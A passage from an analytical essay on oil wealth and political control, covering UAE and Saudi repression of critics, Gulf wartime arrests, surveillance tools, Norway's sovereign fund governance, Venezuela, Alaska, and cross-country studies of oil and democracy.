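After his pardon, Mansoor kept publicising the arrests and trials when almost no one else inside the country still did. Security officers took him from his home on 20 March 2017. In May 2018 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison and fined him a million dirhams. The charges included insulting the "status and prestige" of the country and portraying it as lawless, according to MENA Rights Group's *Human rights defender Ahmed Mansoor facing new terrorism charges in "UAE84" trial*.

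The second mass trial added fifteen years to Ahmed Mansoor's sentence. PEN International's *Take Action for Ahmed Mansoor*, an appeal for November 2026, puts the total at 25 years, which would keep him in prison until 2042. He has reportedly spent his imprisonment in an isolation ward cell without a bed, and the prison has repeatedly refused him family visits.

### The trial of the UAE84

In December 2023, while Dubai hosted the United Nations climate conference, prosecutors charged 84 defendants with running a terrorist organisation called the Justice and Dignity Committee. Human Rights Watch's *UAE* (2025) describes the committee as an independent advocacy group founded in 2010, and reports that the 2013 trial had already convicted 60 or more of these people over their ties to it. The table uses the breakdown in Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Supreme Court sentences 24 more people to life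 in prison* (2025).

| Outcome | July 2024 | After the ruling of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Life in prison | 43 | 67 |
| 15 years | 5 | 5 |
| 10 years | 5 | 5 |
| Case dismissed | 24 | 0 |
| Acquitted | 1 | 1 |
| Companies fined | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | **84** | **84** |

The official count of 83 "individuals" convicted only works if six of them are companies, which leaves 77 people.

The June 2025 ruling concerned 24 men whose cases the lower court had dismissed after finding that the first trial already covered them. The attorney general appealed. Aletihad's *Federal Supreme Court* (2025) sets out his argument that the 2013 judgment dealt only with founding and managing al-Islah, while financing a terrorist organisation and collaborating with one were separate crimes under another law. Courts elsewhere also accept that one course of conduct can break several laws. But it is hard to defend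 prosecuting the second set of crimes ten years after the first, when many of the men had served their time, and then imposing life sentences. The appeal for the 53 people convicted in 2024 consisted of a single hearing, on 4 March 2025. None of them attended, and only one of their lawyers got in.

In September 2026, Stockwood (2026), in *Poet Abdulrahman Yusuf Al-Qaradawi released by presidential pardon*, called for the release of the prisoners from both trials. Lebanon had handed over Al-Qaradawi, an Egyptian poet, in January 2025, and on 27 August 2026 a court in Abu Dhabi sentenced him to ten years for statements he had posted online. The president pardoned him about a week later. Pardons, like housing grants, are given at the ruler's discretion, and nobody can claim them as a right. By the time of the pardon, another foreigner, the South Sudanese commentator Samuel Peter Oyay, had spent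 a year in detention without charge, according to Human Rights Watch's *United Arab Emirates* (2026).

### Spyware, a messaging app and cameras

Mansoor is also the reason outsiders know so much about the spyware. In August 2016 he received text messages that promised secrets about torture in Emirati prisons if he followed a link. He forwarded them to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. There, Bill Marczak and John Scott-Railton opened the link on a test phone, recorded the attack, and traced it to NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments. Within two weeks, Apple fixed the flaws the attack had exploited.

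This identified the software more firmly than its sender. Citizen Lab inferred that the Emirati government was the likely customer, partly from earlier attacks on Mansoor. Better evidence came in January 2019, when Reuters published an investigation of Project Raven, a hacking unit in Abu Dhabi that employed former American intelligence staff. Reporters interviewed nine of them, read thousands of pages of internal documents, and found that Mansoor had been a target. In 2021 three former members of the unit agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million to resolve criminal charges in the United States.

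Anwar Gargash, then minister of state for foreign affairs, acknowledged that the UAE had a "cyber capability" but denied that it spied on Americans or friendly states. His denial did not cover Emirati dissidents. In 2021, after newspapers named the UAE among NSO's customers, the foreign ministry called the allegations of spying on journalists and individuals categorically false.

The evidence about ToTok, a messaging app, is more mixed. Because Emirati networks blocked calls on WhatsApp and Skype, ToTok's free calls attracted millions of users. In December 2019 the New York Times reported, citing American officials familiar with a classified assessment, that the Emirati government used ToTok to track users' conversations and movements. Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who analyzed the app for the newspaper, found that it collected data users had agreed to share and contained no hidden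 malicious code. His findings do not confirm the officials' account, but they are consistent with it, because a government that controlled the app's servers would not need to hack users' phones. ToTok's founders and the telecommunications regulator denied that it was a spying tool.

Police in the United Arab Emirates publicise their camera networks. Abu Dhabi switched on a citywide network called Falcon Eye in 2016. Dubai followed in 2018 with Oyoon ("eyes" in Arabic), which uses AI to recognise faces, and the police credited it with 319 arrests in its first year. They present it as a tool against ordinary crime, and some of its use surely fits that description. Face recognition removes most of the labour of surveillance. Without it, officers can record thousands of streets but cannot watch all the recordings. Outsiders have no comparable evidence on how State Security uses such tools against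 critics, and no Emirati institution outside the rulers' control could make the agency explain.

In early 2026 the High Court in London awarded more than £3 million to Ghanem al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist with asylum in Britain, who had accused Saudi Arabia of hacking his phones with spyware and ordering a physical attack on him in 2018. The kingdom had claimed immunity as a foreign state, but the court rejected that claim in 2022. *Posts Tagged ‘Ahmed Mansoor’*, on humanrightsdefenders.blog, includes a report of the judgment.

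### Saudi sentences and executions

Saudi courts have punished people far less prominent than Mansoor. In 2022 an appeal court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, to 34 years in prison for posts supporting imprisoned activists. Later rulings shortened the term, and she was released in February 2025. Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, was sentenced to death in 2023 over posts and videos, although his two anonymous accounts had about ten followers in total. In 2024 a court replaced the death sentence with 30 years in prison. His influence was too small to explain such a punishment, which makes more sense as a warning to people who think they are too obscure to be noticed.

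Even a request for help can count as criticism. In 2026 the Gulf Centre for Human Rights reported that the Saudi authorities had summoned and threatened a retired soldier for requesting financial assistance online.

Saudi Arabia executed about 345 people in 2024 and about 356 in 2025, both records at the time. Most of the executions in 2025 were for drug offences, and foreigners made up a large share of the people executed for those offences, so the totals are a weaker measure of political repression than they seem. Some cases were political. In June 2025 the state executed the journalist Turki al-Jasser for treason and terrorism, seven years after his arrest. His supporters believe his real offence was an anonymous account that exposed corruption in the royal family.

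### Arrests during the war of 2026

When war with Iran reached the Gulf on 28 February 2026, governments told residents not to share unofficial footage or rumours, and then began making arrests. The table uses Amnesty International's *Gulf states* (2026).

| | Arrests the government announced | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | At least 375, from 3 March to 8 April | Police checked phones door to door near strike sites |
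| Qatar | 313, from 28 February to 9 March | |
| Bahrain | 47, from 1 to 14 March | Local groups counted more than 303 by 5 May; 69 people lost their nationality, along with their families |
| Kuwait | 33, in March | A new court ruled on 204 defendants and imprisoned 25 of them for three to ten years |
| Saudi Arabia | None | At least three foreigners detained; Meta restricted 144 accounts and pages at the government's request |
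| Oman | None | |

The governments' figures add up to 768. Amnesty International's headline total of more than 1,000 is correct only if the Bahraini groups' count is correct.

Governments at war have grounds for restricting some footage, since pictures of a strike can help an enemy aim the next one, and false reports can cause panic. Amnesty International accepts this in principle. But Abu Dhabi's police gave a broader reason for the 109 arrests they announced on 20 March, saying that such posts could "incite public opinion", according to a statement quoted in CP24's *Abu Dhabi police arrest over 100 for filming posting misleading info* (2026). In Bahrain, one man deleted a video of an attack within three hours. The authorities treated his case as a misunderstanding and released him after he signed a pledge of loyalty, but almost six weeks later they revoked his nationality, and in May they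 removed him from the country.

Some of the wartime powers will probably remain. Kuwait's new counterterrorism law covers acts meant to make a public authority do something, which could describe almost any campaign. Its courts later imprisoned former members of parliament that September. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Press crackdowns in Gulf spike following Iran war risk becoming permanent* (2026) warns that such measures often outlive the emergency that prompted them.

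### Why a generous ruler needs force

There are three common explanations for why Emirati rulers imprison people despite providing generous benefits. If those benefits made people content, the rulers would have little to fear from a petition with 133 signatures.

In 2011 the rulers of the Emirates raised salaries and arrested reformers, and they have kept up both since. This doesn't fit the view that benefits and force are substitutes, so that a ruler who spends more on one needs less of the other. Bahrain fits that view fairly well, since its king had less to give and used more violence. Saudi Arabia's 2011 spending package, however, also paid for new jobs in the ministry that runs the police.

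Another explanation is that welfare and repression reinforce each other. Benefits give citizens something to lose, and policing makes it likely that critics will lose it. The Emirati authorities have got critics dismissed from their jobs, had their bank accounts closed, obstructed their university studies and taken away their citizenship, along with everything that comes with it. These punishments would hardly frighten someone who received nothing from the state. Matthew Gray, who coined the term "late rentierism", argues in *Political Economy Dynamics in the Arab Gulf States* (2016) that the monarchies can afford to co-opt, repress and regulate at once as long as rent and state companies bring in enough money.

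Or the ruler may aim benefits and force at different people. He can give most citizens the house and secure job they want, but he cannot satisfy the few who want a parliament without giving up power. The Emirati trials seem to fit this pattern. The defendants were successful people who still spoke out, and many belonged to the country's strongest independent association. The 77 people convicted in the second trial were about one in 18,000 citizens. Foreigners, who receive few of the benefits, seem to be a separate target, since the state can deport them.

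The Emirati evidence favours a mixture of the last two ideas. The state uses force mainly against a small number of organisers and critics, but everyone else can see what those people lost. The evidence gives least support to the idea that welfare and repression are substitutes, though this may still hold for rulers who are short of money and must choose between them.

This conclusion is less secure than the trials suggest. A ruler who feels threatened may increase both spending and repression, so the two could rise together even if neither made the other more effective. The stronger evidence that they reinforce each other is that the government punishes people by taking away their benefits, which a common threat does not explain. But that evidence comes from individual cases, and nobody can say how many Emiratis stay silent for fear of losing a house rather than because they like their government.

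### What cheaper surveillance would change

Cheap surveillance makes benefits a better deterrent because it helps the state identify more critics. Suppose a citizen's job, house and other privileges are worth $60,000 a year more than he could earn without them. If the state identifies one private critic in a thousand, speaking up costs him an average of $60 a year, leaving prison aside. If it identifies one in ten, the average cost rises a hundredfold to $6,000, even though the state spends no more on benefits.

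But surveillance could also make generosity unnecessary. In the earlier example of a threatened ruler with 100 units of rent, sharing was worth 63 units to him and repression 68. If surveillance cuts the cost of repression from 20 units to 10 and its failure rate from 15 percent to 5, repression is worth 85.5, and a selfish ruler has a strong reason to stop sharing. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil rulers share widely because they fear organised movements. A ruler who can find the organisers before they have a movement no longer has that reason to share.

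Several things would slow him down. Cutting established benefits might turn contented people into critics faster than he could arrest them. He would also depend on the people who run the system and have to keep paying them well, at least until machines could replace police and soldiers. And a ruler learns less from surveillance about what people think once they know he is listening. A journalist in Riyadh told Amnesty International during the war that "no one speaks openly about what is happening or how they feel".

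So far, the Emirates has improved its surveillance of citizens without becoming less generous to them. It extended its salary support to 2040 and was still giving away houses in 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because a state with so much oil for so few citizens has little need to save money. A poorer oil state, such as Bahrain, would be a better test if it acquired the same surveillance tools and then had to decide which benefits to keep.

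## Norway: democratic control established before the oil

Norway's government receives about as much oil and gas income per resident as Saudi Arabia's receives per citizen, and it owns the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world. But Norwegians have voted several governments out of office since the first big discovery in 1969, and no minister can spend money from the fund without a vote in parliament. The usual explanation is that Norway was a democracy before it had any oil, so the money went to politicians who already answered to voters.

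### Norway in 1969

The American company Phillips Petroleum found the giant Ekofisk field under the North Sea on 23 December 1969 (*Norwegian oil and gas technology and know how driving deep water activity*, The National Law Review). By then Norway had had a constitution for 155 years, and its cabinets had depended on the support of parliament, the Storting, since 1884. All men could vote from 1898 and all women from 1913. In September 1969 a coalition government kept its majority by only two seats.

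Norwegian courts had claimed the right to set aside unconstitutional laws since the nineteenth century. Most newspapers backed a party, so every government faced some hostile papers. Tax revenue was roughly a third of GDP, and a new value-added tax of 20 percent took effect nine days after the discovery.

Few civil servants knew much about oil, but the industry ministry found people who did. In 1968 it hired Farouk al-Kasim, an Iraqi geologist who had worked for the foreign-owned company that ran Iraq's oil industry. He helped design the system that Norway later adopted. According to Gassco, which operates Norway's gas pipelines, Norwegians studied countries where resource wealth had led to short-term decisions and a loss of control.

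### From state ownership to a savings fund

An act of 1963 had already made Norway's undersea resources the property of the state. Gulf states also own their oil, so state ownership cannot explain why the two turned out so differently, but in Norway an elected parliament controlled the state.

The Storting's first concern was foreign companies. According to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum (2017), the debate before a 1972 referendum on joining the European Community made self-determination a central idea in Norwegian politics. On 7 June 1971 the Storting's industry committee summed up its views on oil in ten points, later known as the "ten oil commandments". Rolf Hellem, a Labour member and former railway station master, drafted them, according to Equinor's *The ten commandments of the railway worker*. The first required national supervision and control of all operations. Others called for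 a state oil company, landing the oil in Norway, and protection for existing industries and nature. None dealt with how much of the money to save.

On 14 June 1972 the Storting voted to create a state oil company, Statoil, and a separate regulator, according to the industry association Offshore Norge. The minority government that proposed them needed other parties' votes. The industry committee wanted Statoil to have commercial freedom but also "parliamentary control and direction", according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum. Three months later voters rejected membership of the European Community, and the government, which had campaigned for it, resigned.

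Parliament had to reassert that control in the 1980s, when Statoil's income had grown so large that politicians in several parties feared the company would become too powerful. From 1985 the state took over much of Statoil's share of the oil fields, so that the income went straight to the treasury.

The state also taxes oil companies heavily. In 1975, after oil prices had soared, the Storting added a special tax to the ordinary tax on company profits. The ordinary tax is now 22 percent of profits, and the special tax is 71.8 percent of what remains, for a combined rate of 78 percent. On a barrel that sells for $70 and costs $10 to produce, the state collects $46.80 and the company keeps $13.20. Through deductions, the state bears 78 percent of the companies' costs, which is one reason they continue to invest.

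For two decades Norway was not especially careful with its oil money. In the 1970s it borrowed abroad against oil income it had not yet received, and the price collapse of 1986 forced a painful adjustment. The Storting created a savings fund in 1990, but budget deficits had used up the oil revenue, so the government made no deposit until 1996, more than 26 years after the Ekofisk discovery. The fund is an account at the central bank, Norges Bank, and has been called the Government Pension Fund Global since 2006, according to the Centre for Public Impact.

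Norway therefore had democratic control of its oil from the beginning, but it didn't regularly save the revenue until much later. Britain was also a democracy when it found oil in the North Sea at about the same time, and it stayed one, but its governments spent the revenue and set up no national fund. Democracy may explain why voters in both countries kept control of the money, but not why Norway saved so much of it.

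### How much the government can spend

By law, all the state's net income from oil and gas goes into the fund, and only parliament can decide to take money out. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework* also sets out the spending rule that has applied since 2001. Over time, the government should spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. The ministry first estimated that return at 4 percent a year and lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017.

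The fund held 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). The rule gives:

0.03 × 22,014 billion = 660 billion kroner a year

At the old rate of 4 percent, the figure would be 881 billion. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) reports that the government proposed to spend 608.4 billion in 2027. In November, the governing Labour Party agreed to add another 7.4 billion in negotiations with parties whose votes it wanted. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026) lists the agreed measures, which include more money for hospitals and nurseries, cheaper diesel and help with dental bills for people over 75. The new total of 615.8 billion is still only 2.8 percent of the fund, or about 110,000 kroner (roughly $11,000) for each of Norway's 5.6 million residents.

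The rule protects the budget from sudden changes in the oil price but makes it depend on financial markets instead. If the fund lost 30 percent of its value, the same 615.8 billion would be 4 percent of what was left. The government would not have to cut spending immediately, because the rule lets it spread the adjustment over several years. *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (Tollersrud 2026) describes the welfare state as wholly dependent on the fund's returns. This slightly overstates the dependence, since the fund pays for about a quarter of government spending and taxes on the rest of the economy pay for most of the remainder.

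The 3 percent rate also seems cautious, since the fund earned an average of 4.3 percent a year after inflation and costs between 1998 and 2025, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures*. Voters might want the government to spend the difference, and Kuwait's elected members did fight for larger benefits. In Norway, the Progress Party campaigned for years to spend more of the oil money. But Siv Jensen, a finance minister from that party, lowered the rate to 3 percent in 2017. Once in government, the party had to win support from others and answer for the economy as a whole.

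### Who can do what

The table's descriptions of powers come mainly from the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Governance framework* and its *GAPP Principle 10*, which assesses the fund against international principles.

| | Powers over the fund | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Decides how much to withdraw; considers major changes in risk before they take effect | Leaves individual investments to the central bank |
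| Finance ministry | Writes the investment rules; reports to parliament every year | Cannot withdraw money without parliament's decision |
| Central bank | Invests the money through a special division | Must follow the ministry's rules and publish reports |
| Auditors | The Auditor General checks the ministry; a supervisory council and an outside firm check the central bank's board | Cannot direct investments |
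| Press | Can examine the fund's published holdings and question those in charge | Has no formal power |

A Norwegian prime minister who wanted 10 billion kroner from the fund for a favourite project would need a majority in parliament. The central bank would have no lawful basis for paying without parliament's approval. The prime minister also could not replace the Auditor General or the supervisory council with friends, because parliament appoints them. Saudi Arabia has no institution that could stop the crown prince in the same way.

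A weak point in the Norwegian arrangement is that the government appoints all nine members of the central bank's board, although they serve fixed terms. In 2022 it chose Jens Stoltenberg, a former Labour prime minister who was leading NATO at the time, as governor. Critics doubted that he could be independent of a Labour government led by an old colleague. He stayed at NATO instead and later became finance minister.

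These checks protect the fund from individual politicians, but not from parliament. The 3 percent rule is a political commitment, and governments spent more than that during the pandemic. A parliamentary majority could abandon the rule, and the constitution does not prevent parliament from spending the entire fund.

### The dispute over the fund's ethics

In a single day in 2025, the Storting changed what the fund could do, after an argument that began over the war in Gaza. In June, members rejected a proposal to make the fund sell its shares in every company active in the Palestinian territories, according to The Algemeiner's *Norway Lawmakers Oppose Blanket Ban by Wealth Fund* (2025). In August, the press reported on the fund's investments in companies linked to Israel's military. After a public outcry, the fund sold its shares in 11 Israeli companies, according to The Nordic Page's *Norway's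 Oil Fund Sells Holdings in 11 Israeli Companies Amid Gaza Outcry* (2025).

The fund's independent Council on Ethics could advise the central bank to exclude a company. On the council's advice, the fund sold its stake in Caterpillar, the American maker of bulldozers used in the Palestinian territories, and the United States objected publicly. Stoltenberg, by then finance minister, feared that the same rules would force the fund to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules* (2025).

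On 4 November Labour proposed suspending the Council's recommendations, and the Storting agreed by 85 votes to 17. Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025) reports that Labour voted against its usual allies. There was no committee review or public hearing before the vote, according to *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, a timeline by ICAN Norway, which campaigns against nuclear weapons. Cecilie Hellestveit resigned from the Council in protest. She says in Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025) that the fund would never have had to sell its technology shares.

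In October 2026, a government committee proposed new ethics rules for the Oil Fund. The rules would give the central bank more responsibility for following up companies, according to *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (NHH, 2026). They would also let the fund invest in some companies that help make nuclear weapons. A Green politician called this "completely crazy" in *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026), while the Progress Party welcomed it. The government will make its own proposal after a public consultation.

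Parliament made this decision hastily, partly because of pressure from a foreign government and possibly because of a risk that did not exist. Still, everyone could see who had voted for the suspension, and a member of the Council could attack the finance minister in the international press without being imprisoned. Opponents can try to reverse the decision in parliament or at the next election.

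### Who held power when the money came

Gulf oil income mostly went to families that already ruled. Britain had treaties with the sheikhs of Bahrain and the future Emirates from the nineteenth century, Kuwait from 1899 and Qatar from 1916. Britain protected them from attack in return for control of their foreign relations. It recognised one sheikh in each territory as entitled to sign contracts with oil companies, and the early payments went to him. Saudi Arabia's founder, Abdulaziz, had instead conquered most of the country himself, but he too was firmly in charge when he signed an oil agreement with an American company in 1933.

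Checks on Gulf rulers before oil were weak. Kuwait's ruler could close the merchants' council of 1938 by force because the council had no secure legal position and no army. A politician who tried to do the same in Norway would have faced a parliament with almost a century of experience in removing governments.

These cases suggest that oil money strengthens whoever controls the state when it arrives. Venezuela and Alaska are useful tests of this idea.

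| | First large oil income | Government at the time | Later government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Gulf monarchies | 1930s to 1960s | Ruling families, under British protection | The same families |
| Venezuela | 1920s | Military dictator | Mostly dictators until 1958, then four decades of democracy, then authoritarian rule |
| Norway | 1970s | Elected | Elected |
| Alaska | 1969 | Elected, within the United States | Elected, within the United States |

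### Venezuela

Venezuela began exporting large amounts of oil under Juan Vicente Gómez, who ruled until he died in 1935. It became a lasting democracy only after a revolt removed another dictator in 1958. The main parties agreed to respect election results and share government posts. Oil money probably helped them keep the agreement, because they could offer benefits to businesses, unions and the army without taxing anyone heavily. Oil may therefore have supported democracy for a time, rather than simply preserving the original dictatorship.

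Venezuela had been a democracy for fifteen years when oil prices quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. In 1974, long before Norway, it set up a fund to save part of the new income abroad. But Congress had given President Carlos Andrés Pérez sweeping economic powers, and the fund soon invested in state companies at home. The government also borrowed heavily. When oil prices fell in the 1980s, so did living standards. In 1989 Pérez, back in office, raised fuel prices. The resulting rise in bus fares set off riots, and soldiers and police killed hundreds of people.

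By 1998 many Venezuelan voters had lost faith in the old parties, and they elected Hugo Chávez, an army officer who had led a failed coup six years earlier. Oil was very cheap when he was elected, but it rose above $100 a barrel during his presidency. He added loyal judges to the supreme court and dismissed about 18,000 employees of the state oil company after a strike. From 2005 he also used a fund to spend oil money and central bank reserves outside the ordinary budget, with little scrutiny from the legislature. Under his successor, Nicolás Maduro, the courts stripped an opposition-controlled legislature of its powers. In 2024 the authorities declared Maduro re-elected without publishing detailed results, while tallies collected by the opposition showed that he had lost by a wide margin.

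Venezuela's first oil boom came before democracy, so if we count from that boom, the country does not contradict the lesson from Norway. But an elected government managed the far larger boom of the 1970s, and already having a democracy did not protect the country when its parties relied on oil revenue to keep their supporters.

### Alaska

In 1969, only ten years after becoming a state, Alaska sold drilling rights for $900 million, several times its annual budget. It spent the money within a few years, and many residents thought politicians had wasted it. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into a permanent fund. Since 1982 the state has used the fund's earnings to pay almost every resident, including children, an equal yearly dividend. Unlike a Gulf ruler, who can withhold a house or a job from a critic, an Alaskan official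 cannot withhold the dividend.

The dividend is still less secure than many Alaskans thought. In 2016, when the state was short of money after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker cut it roughly in half, to $1,022. The state supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature has to approve dividend funding each year and that the governor can veto it. In 2018 voters elected a governor who promised to restore the full amount, but legislators usually refused to pay it, and the 2025 dividend was $1,000.

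The right to vote does not guarantee larger benefits. Saudi public employees, who had no vote, got their allowances back in 2017, after seven months, while Alaskan voters did not get their full dividend back. Alaskans could take the governor to court, replace him and see how their legislators had voted, but they also had to choose between larger dividends, public services and new taxes. The state had abolished its income tax in 1980, and few politicians wanted to bring it back.

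Alaska's survival as a democracy is weak evidence about how oil affects democracy, because a governor who cancelled elections would face federal courts and the United States army, neither of which depends on Alaskan oil.

### Timing, institutions or the size of the rents

Timing explains much of the difference between Norway and the Gulf, but Venezuela in the 1970s does not fit any simple version of the argument. A democracy's age is not decisive either. Botswana had been independent for only a year when prospectors found its first big diamond deposit in 1967, and it has held regular elections ever since.

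A better argument is that the quality of institutions matters more than their age. Norway's parliament could take income away from the state oil company, while Venezuela's Congress handed economic powers to the president just as the oil money arrived. But people tend to judge institutions by how they turned out. In the 1970s, Venezuela looked like one of Latin America's most stable democracies, when several of its neighbours had military governments. To test the argument fairly, researchers would have to rate institutions as they were before the windfall, without knowing what came next.

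The share of government revenue that comes from rents looks more important than the amount per person, which does not explain much because Norway and Saudi Arabia receive similar amounts. Oil supplied well over half of Venezuela's government revenue in most years of its democracy, and 55 percent of Saudi Arabia's in 2025. Norway's fund covers only about a quarter of spending, so its government still needs people who work and pay tax. Alaska has relied on oil for most of its own revenue for decades and remains a democracy, but it belongs to a much larger country that protects it.

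The share of government revenue that comes from oil also depends partly on history. Oil made up a modest share of Norway's revenue because the country already had shipping, industry and a working tax system, and it kept taxing its people after the oil money came. The Gulf sheikhdoms had little else to tax. Norway's strong parliament and its other sources of revenue came from the same history, so comparing a handful of countries cannot establish which mattered more. Cross-country statistics can compare many more cases, but they also have trouble separating these causes.

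## What the cases have in common and what cross-country statistics add

The table compares the eight countries. The entries for Kuwait and the Emirates follow the ranking in Herb (2017), *Ontology and Methodology in the Study of the Resource Curse*, where there is no dollar figure for income per citizen. Per-resident figures understate income per citizen, especially in Oman.

| | Oil and gas income per citizen, per year | Organised threat when welfare began | Who benefits | Citizens' voice | Later withdrawals |
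|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | Over $8,000 (per resident, 1995–2014) | Marxist rebellion | Citizens (57% of residents) | None that binds the sultan | Services kept; fuel subsidies cut in 2016 |
| Equatorial Guinea | Over $8,000 (per resident, 1995–2014) | No mass movement | Mainly the president's circle | None in practice | Little to withdraw |
| Saudi Arabia | $8,000 (2025) | Strikes and Arab nationalist groups, 1950s and 1960s | Citizens (56%); princes get more | None | Allowances cut in 2016, restored in 2017, cut again in 2020 |
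| Qatar | $120,000 (2025) | Strikes and protests, 1963 | Citizens (about 12%); original Qataris get more | None | Council elections ended in 2024 |
| Kuwait | Among the world's three highest | Merchants' movement of 1938; Arab nationalists in the 1950s | Citizens (32%) | Elected parliament until 2024 | Parliament suspended; about 70,000 people lost citizenship |
| Bahrain | Lower than its neighbours' | Strikes and a mass movement, 1954–56 | Citizens (47%); Sunnis favoured for state jobs | Elected lower house with little power | Over 2,000 suspected protesters lost public jobs in 2011 |
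| United Arab Emirates | Among the world's three highest | None at home; rebels in neighbouring Oman | Citizens (about 12%); most generous in Abu Dhabi | Half the seats on an advisory council | Critics lost jobs and citizenship |
| Norway | About the Saudi level (per resident) | None; elections and welfare came before oil | Nearly all legal residents | Elected parliament, independent courts | None |

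Most of the rulers who shared wealth widely had faced a movement that might have taken over the state. The Emirates fit this pattern worst, because Abu Dhabi had no rebellion in 1966, when Sheikh Zayed, with British help, replaced his thrifty brother and began to spend. The Gulf states with the most oil money per citizen also have the smallest share of citizens in their populations. Bahrain is the exception, because it has less oil money per citizen than Saudi Arabia but a larger share of foreigners.

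Oil-funded security did not lead any ruler in the table to give citizens a binding say in government. Kuwait is the hardest case to fit to this pattern, because its parliament coexisted with great oil wealth for most of six decades. Gulf rulers have also found it easier to end elections than to cut pay, although Saudi Arabia, which had no national elections, cut government employees' allowances twice.

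Herb explains why so many foreigners live in the richest states. Their governments can hire most citizens who finish school or university, at wages that pay for a first-world standard of living. Private employers then bring in cheaper workers from abroad, who rarely become citizens. Herb points out that this division of the workforce occurs in most of the countries with the highest rents, though writers on the resource curse mostly treat it as a local oddity. Norway and Trinidad have high rents and no such division, so it isn't inevitable.

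### Does oil prevent democracy?

Six of the eight cases are neighbours, so they are a poor basis for general claims about oil. Political scientists have tried to find a better basis by comparing many countries, but have reached conflicting answers.

In 2001 Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to relate each country's democracy score, from 0 to 10, to its oil exports as a share of GDP five years earlier. He held constant the country's income, the Muslim share of its population, its membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and its earlier democracy score. A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria scored about 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have. Equal reliance on other minerals lowered the score by 2.1 points, but, as rentier theory predicts, exports of food and other crops did not lower it.

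Ross also tried to explain how oil had this effect. When he added a measure of personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 percent. Adding government consumption shrank it by 7 percent, and adding military spending by 6 percent. These are crude measures of taxation, co-optation and repression, and none comes close to explaining the whole effect.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that comparisons between countries confuse the effect of oil with the effects of other differences. Saudi Arabia, for example, differs from Denmark in many lasting ways, and its king ruled without elections before he had any oil. They therefore compared each country with itself over time, using country fixed effects, which remove the influence of anything about a country that never changes. Their data covered 163 countries from 1800 to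 2006. They found no sign that more oil income made countries less democratic, and in their main test it made them slightly more so. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries one at a time. Resources might have hurt democracy in eight of them and seemed to help it in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

Ross had already reported, in a footnote to his 2001 article, that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant once he used country fixed effects.

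Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran Haber and Menaldo's analysis with one main change, letting the effect of oil differ before and after about 1980. They had a good historical reason. As late as 1949, only four countries produced at least $100 worth of oil per person, in 2007 dollars. Foreign companies such as Exxon and BP kept most of the rents until the 1970s, so oil could do little to make rulers less dependent on their people. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

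Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate, about 1.7 percent a year. Between 1981 and 2002, the rate was 3.7 percent for those without oil and 1.6 percent for those with it. If those rates applied every year, 56 percent of dictatorships without oil would become democracies over the 22 years, compared with 29 percent of those with oil. Among those producing more than $500 worth of oil per person, only 15 percent would.

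### Why the studies disagree

Oil states became more democratic on average after the mid-1970s, but other countries moved further and faster toward democracy. Haber and Menaldo took the gains in many oil states as evidence against a resource curse. Andersen and Ross reply that Haber and Menaldo needed a control group. A drug may be holding patients back if they improve by 10 points while similar patients without it improve by 30, but a doctor who saw only the treated patients would think it worked.

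This criticism doesn't apply to all of Haber and Menaldo's work, because in some tests they compared oil states with neighbours that had few resources. But Andersen and Ross reran that comparison in four versions, allowing the effect of oil to change in 1980. The effect became more negative in all four, and the change was statistically significant in three.

Andersen and Ross make the stronger argument about timing, but the size of their effect is uncertain. In one version of their analysis, about $2,600 of extra oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the break is set in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is set in 1984. They also lacked reliable dates for when each government took control of its oil, so they could not test directly whether nationalisation caused the change.

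Oil also explains only a small part of the political change in these countries. Andersen and Ross estimate that after the mid-1980s it accounted for about 4.5 percent of the changes in democracy scores within authoritarian oil states. They think their method understates the effect, but even if the true figure were several times larger, other causes would explain most of the variation.

### Why controlling for income can mislead

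Studies of oil and democracy usually hold national income constant, because richer countries tend to be more democratic. Herb pointed out in 2005 that this can make oil look more harmful than it is, since many oil countries are rich only because of their oil.

Suppose two neighbouring countries each have an income of $2,000 per person and a democracy score of 2 out of 10. One finds oil, and its income rises to $40,000 while its score stays at 2. The other stays poor and also still scores 2, so the oil made the first country rich without making it less democratic. But most other countries with incomes of $40,000 score about 9, so an analysis that holds income constant would attribute a 7-point shortfall to oil.

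Ross's 2001 article includes enough detail to work out how much this matters. He imagined a country of 20 million people with an income of $1,720 each that discovers an oil field worth $10 billion a year. Its economy grows from $34.4 billion to $44.4 billion, and oil exports become 22.5 percent of the total. The predicted change in its democracy score is

−0.0346 × 22.5 + 0.922 × ln(44.4 ÷ 34.4) = −0.78 + 0.24 = −0.54

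The first term is the harm from relying on oil, and the second is the benefit from higher income. Ignoring the benefit would overstate the harm by almost half.

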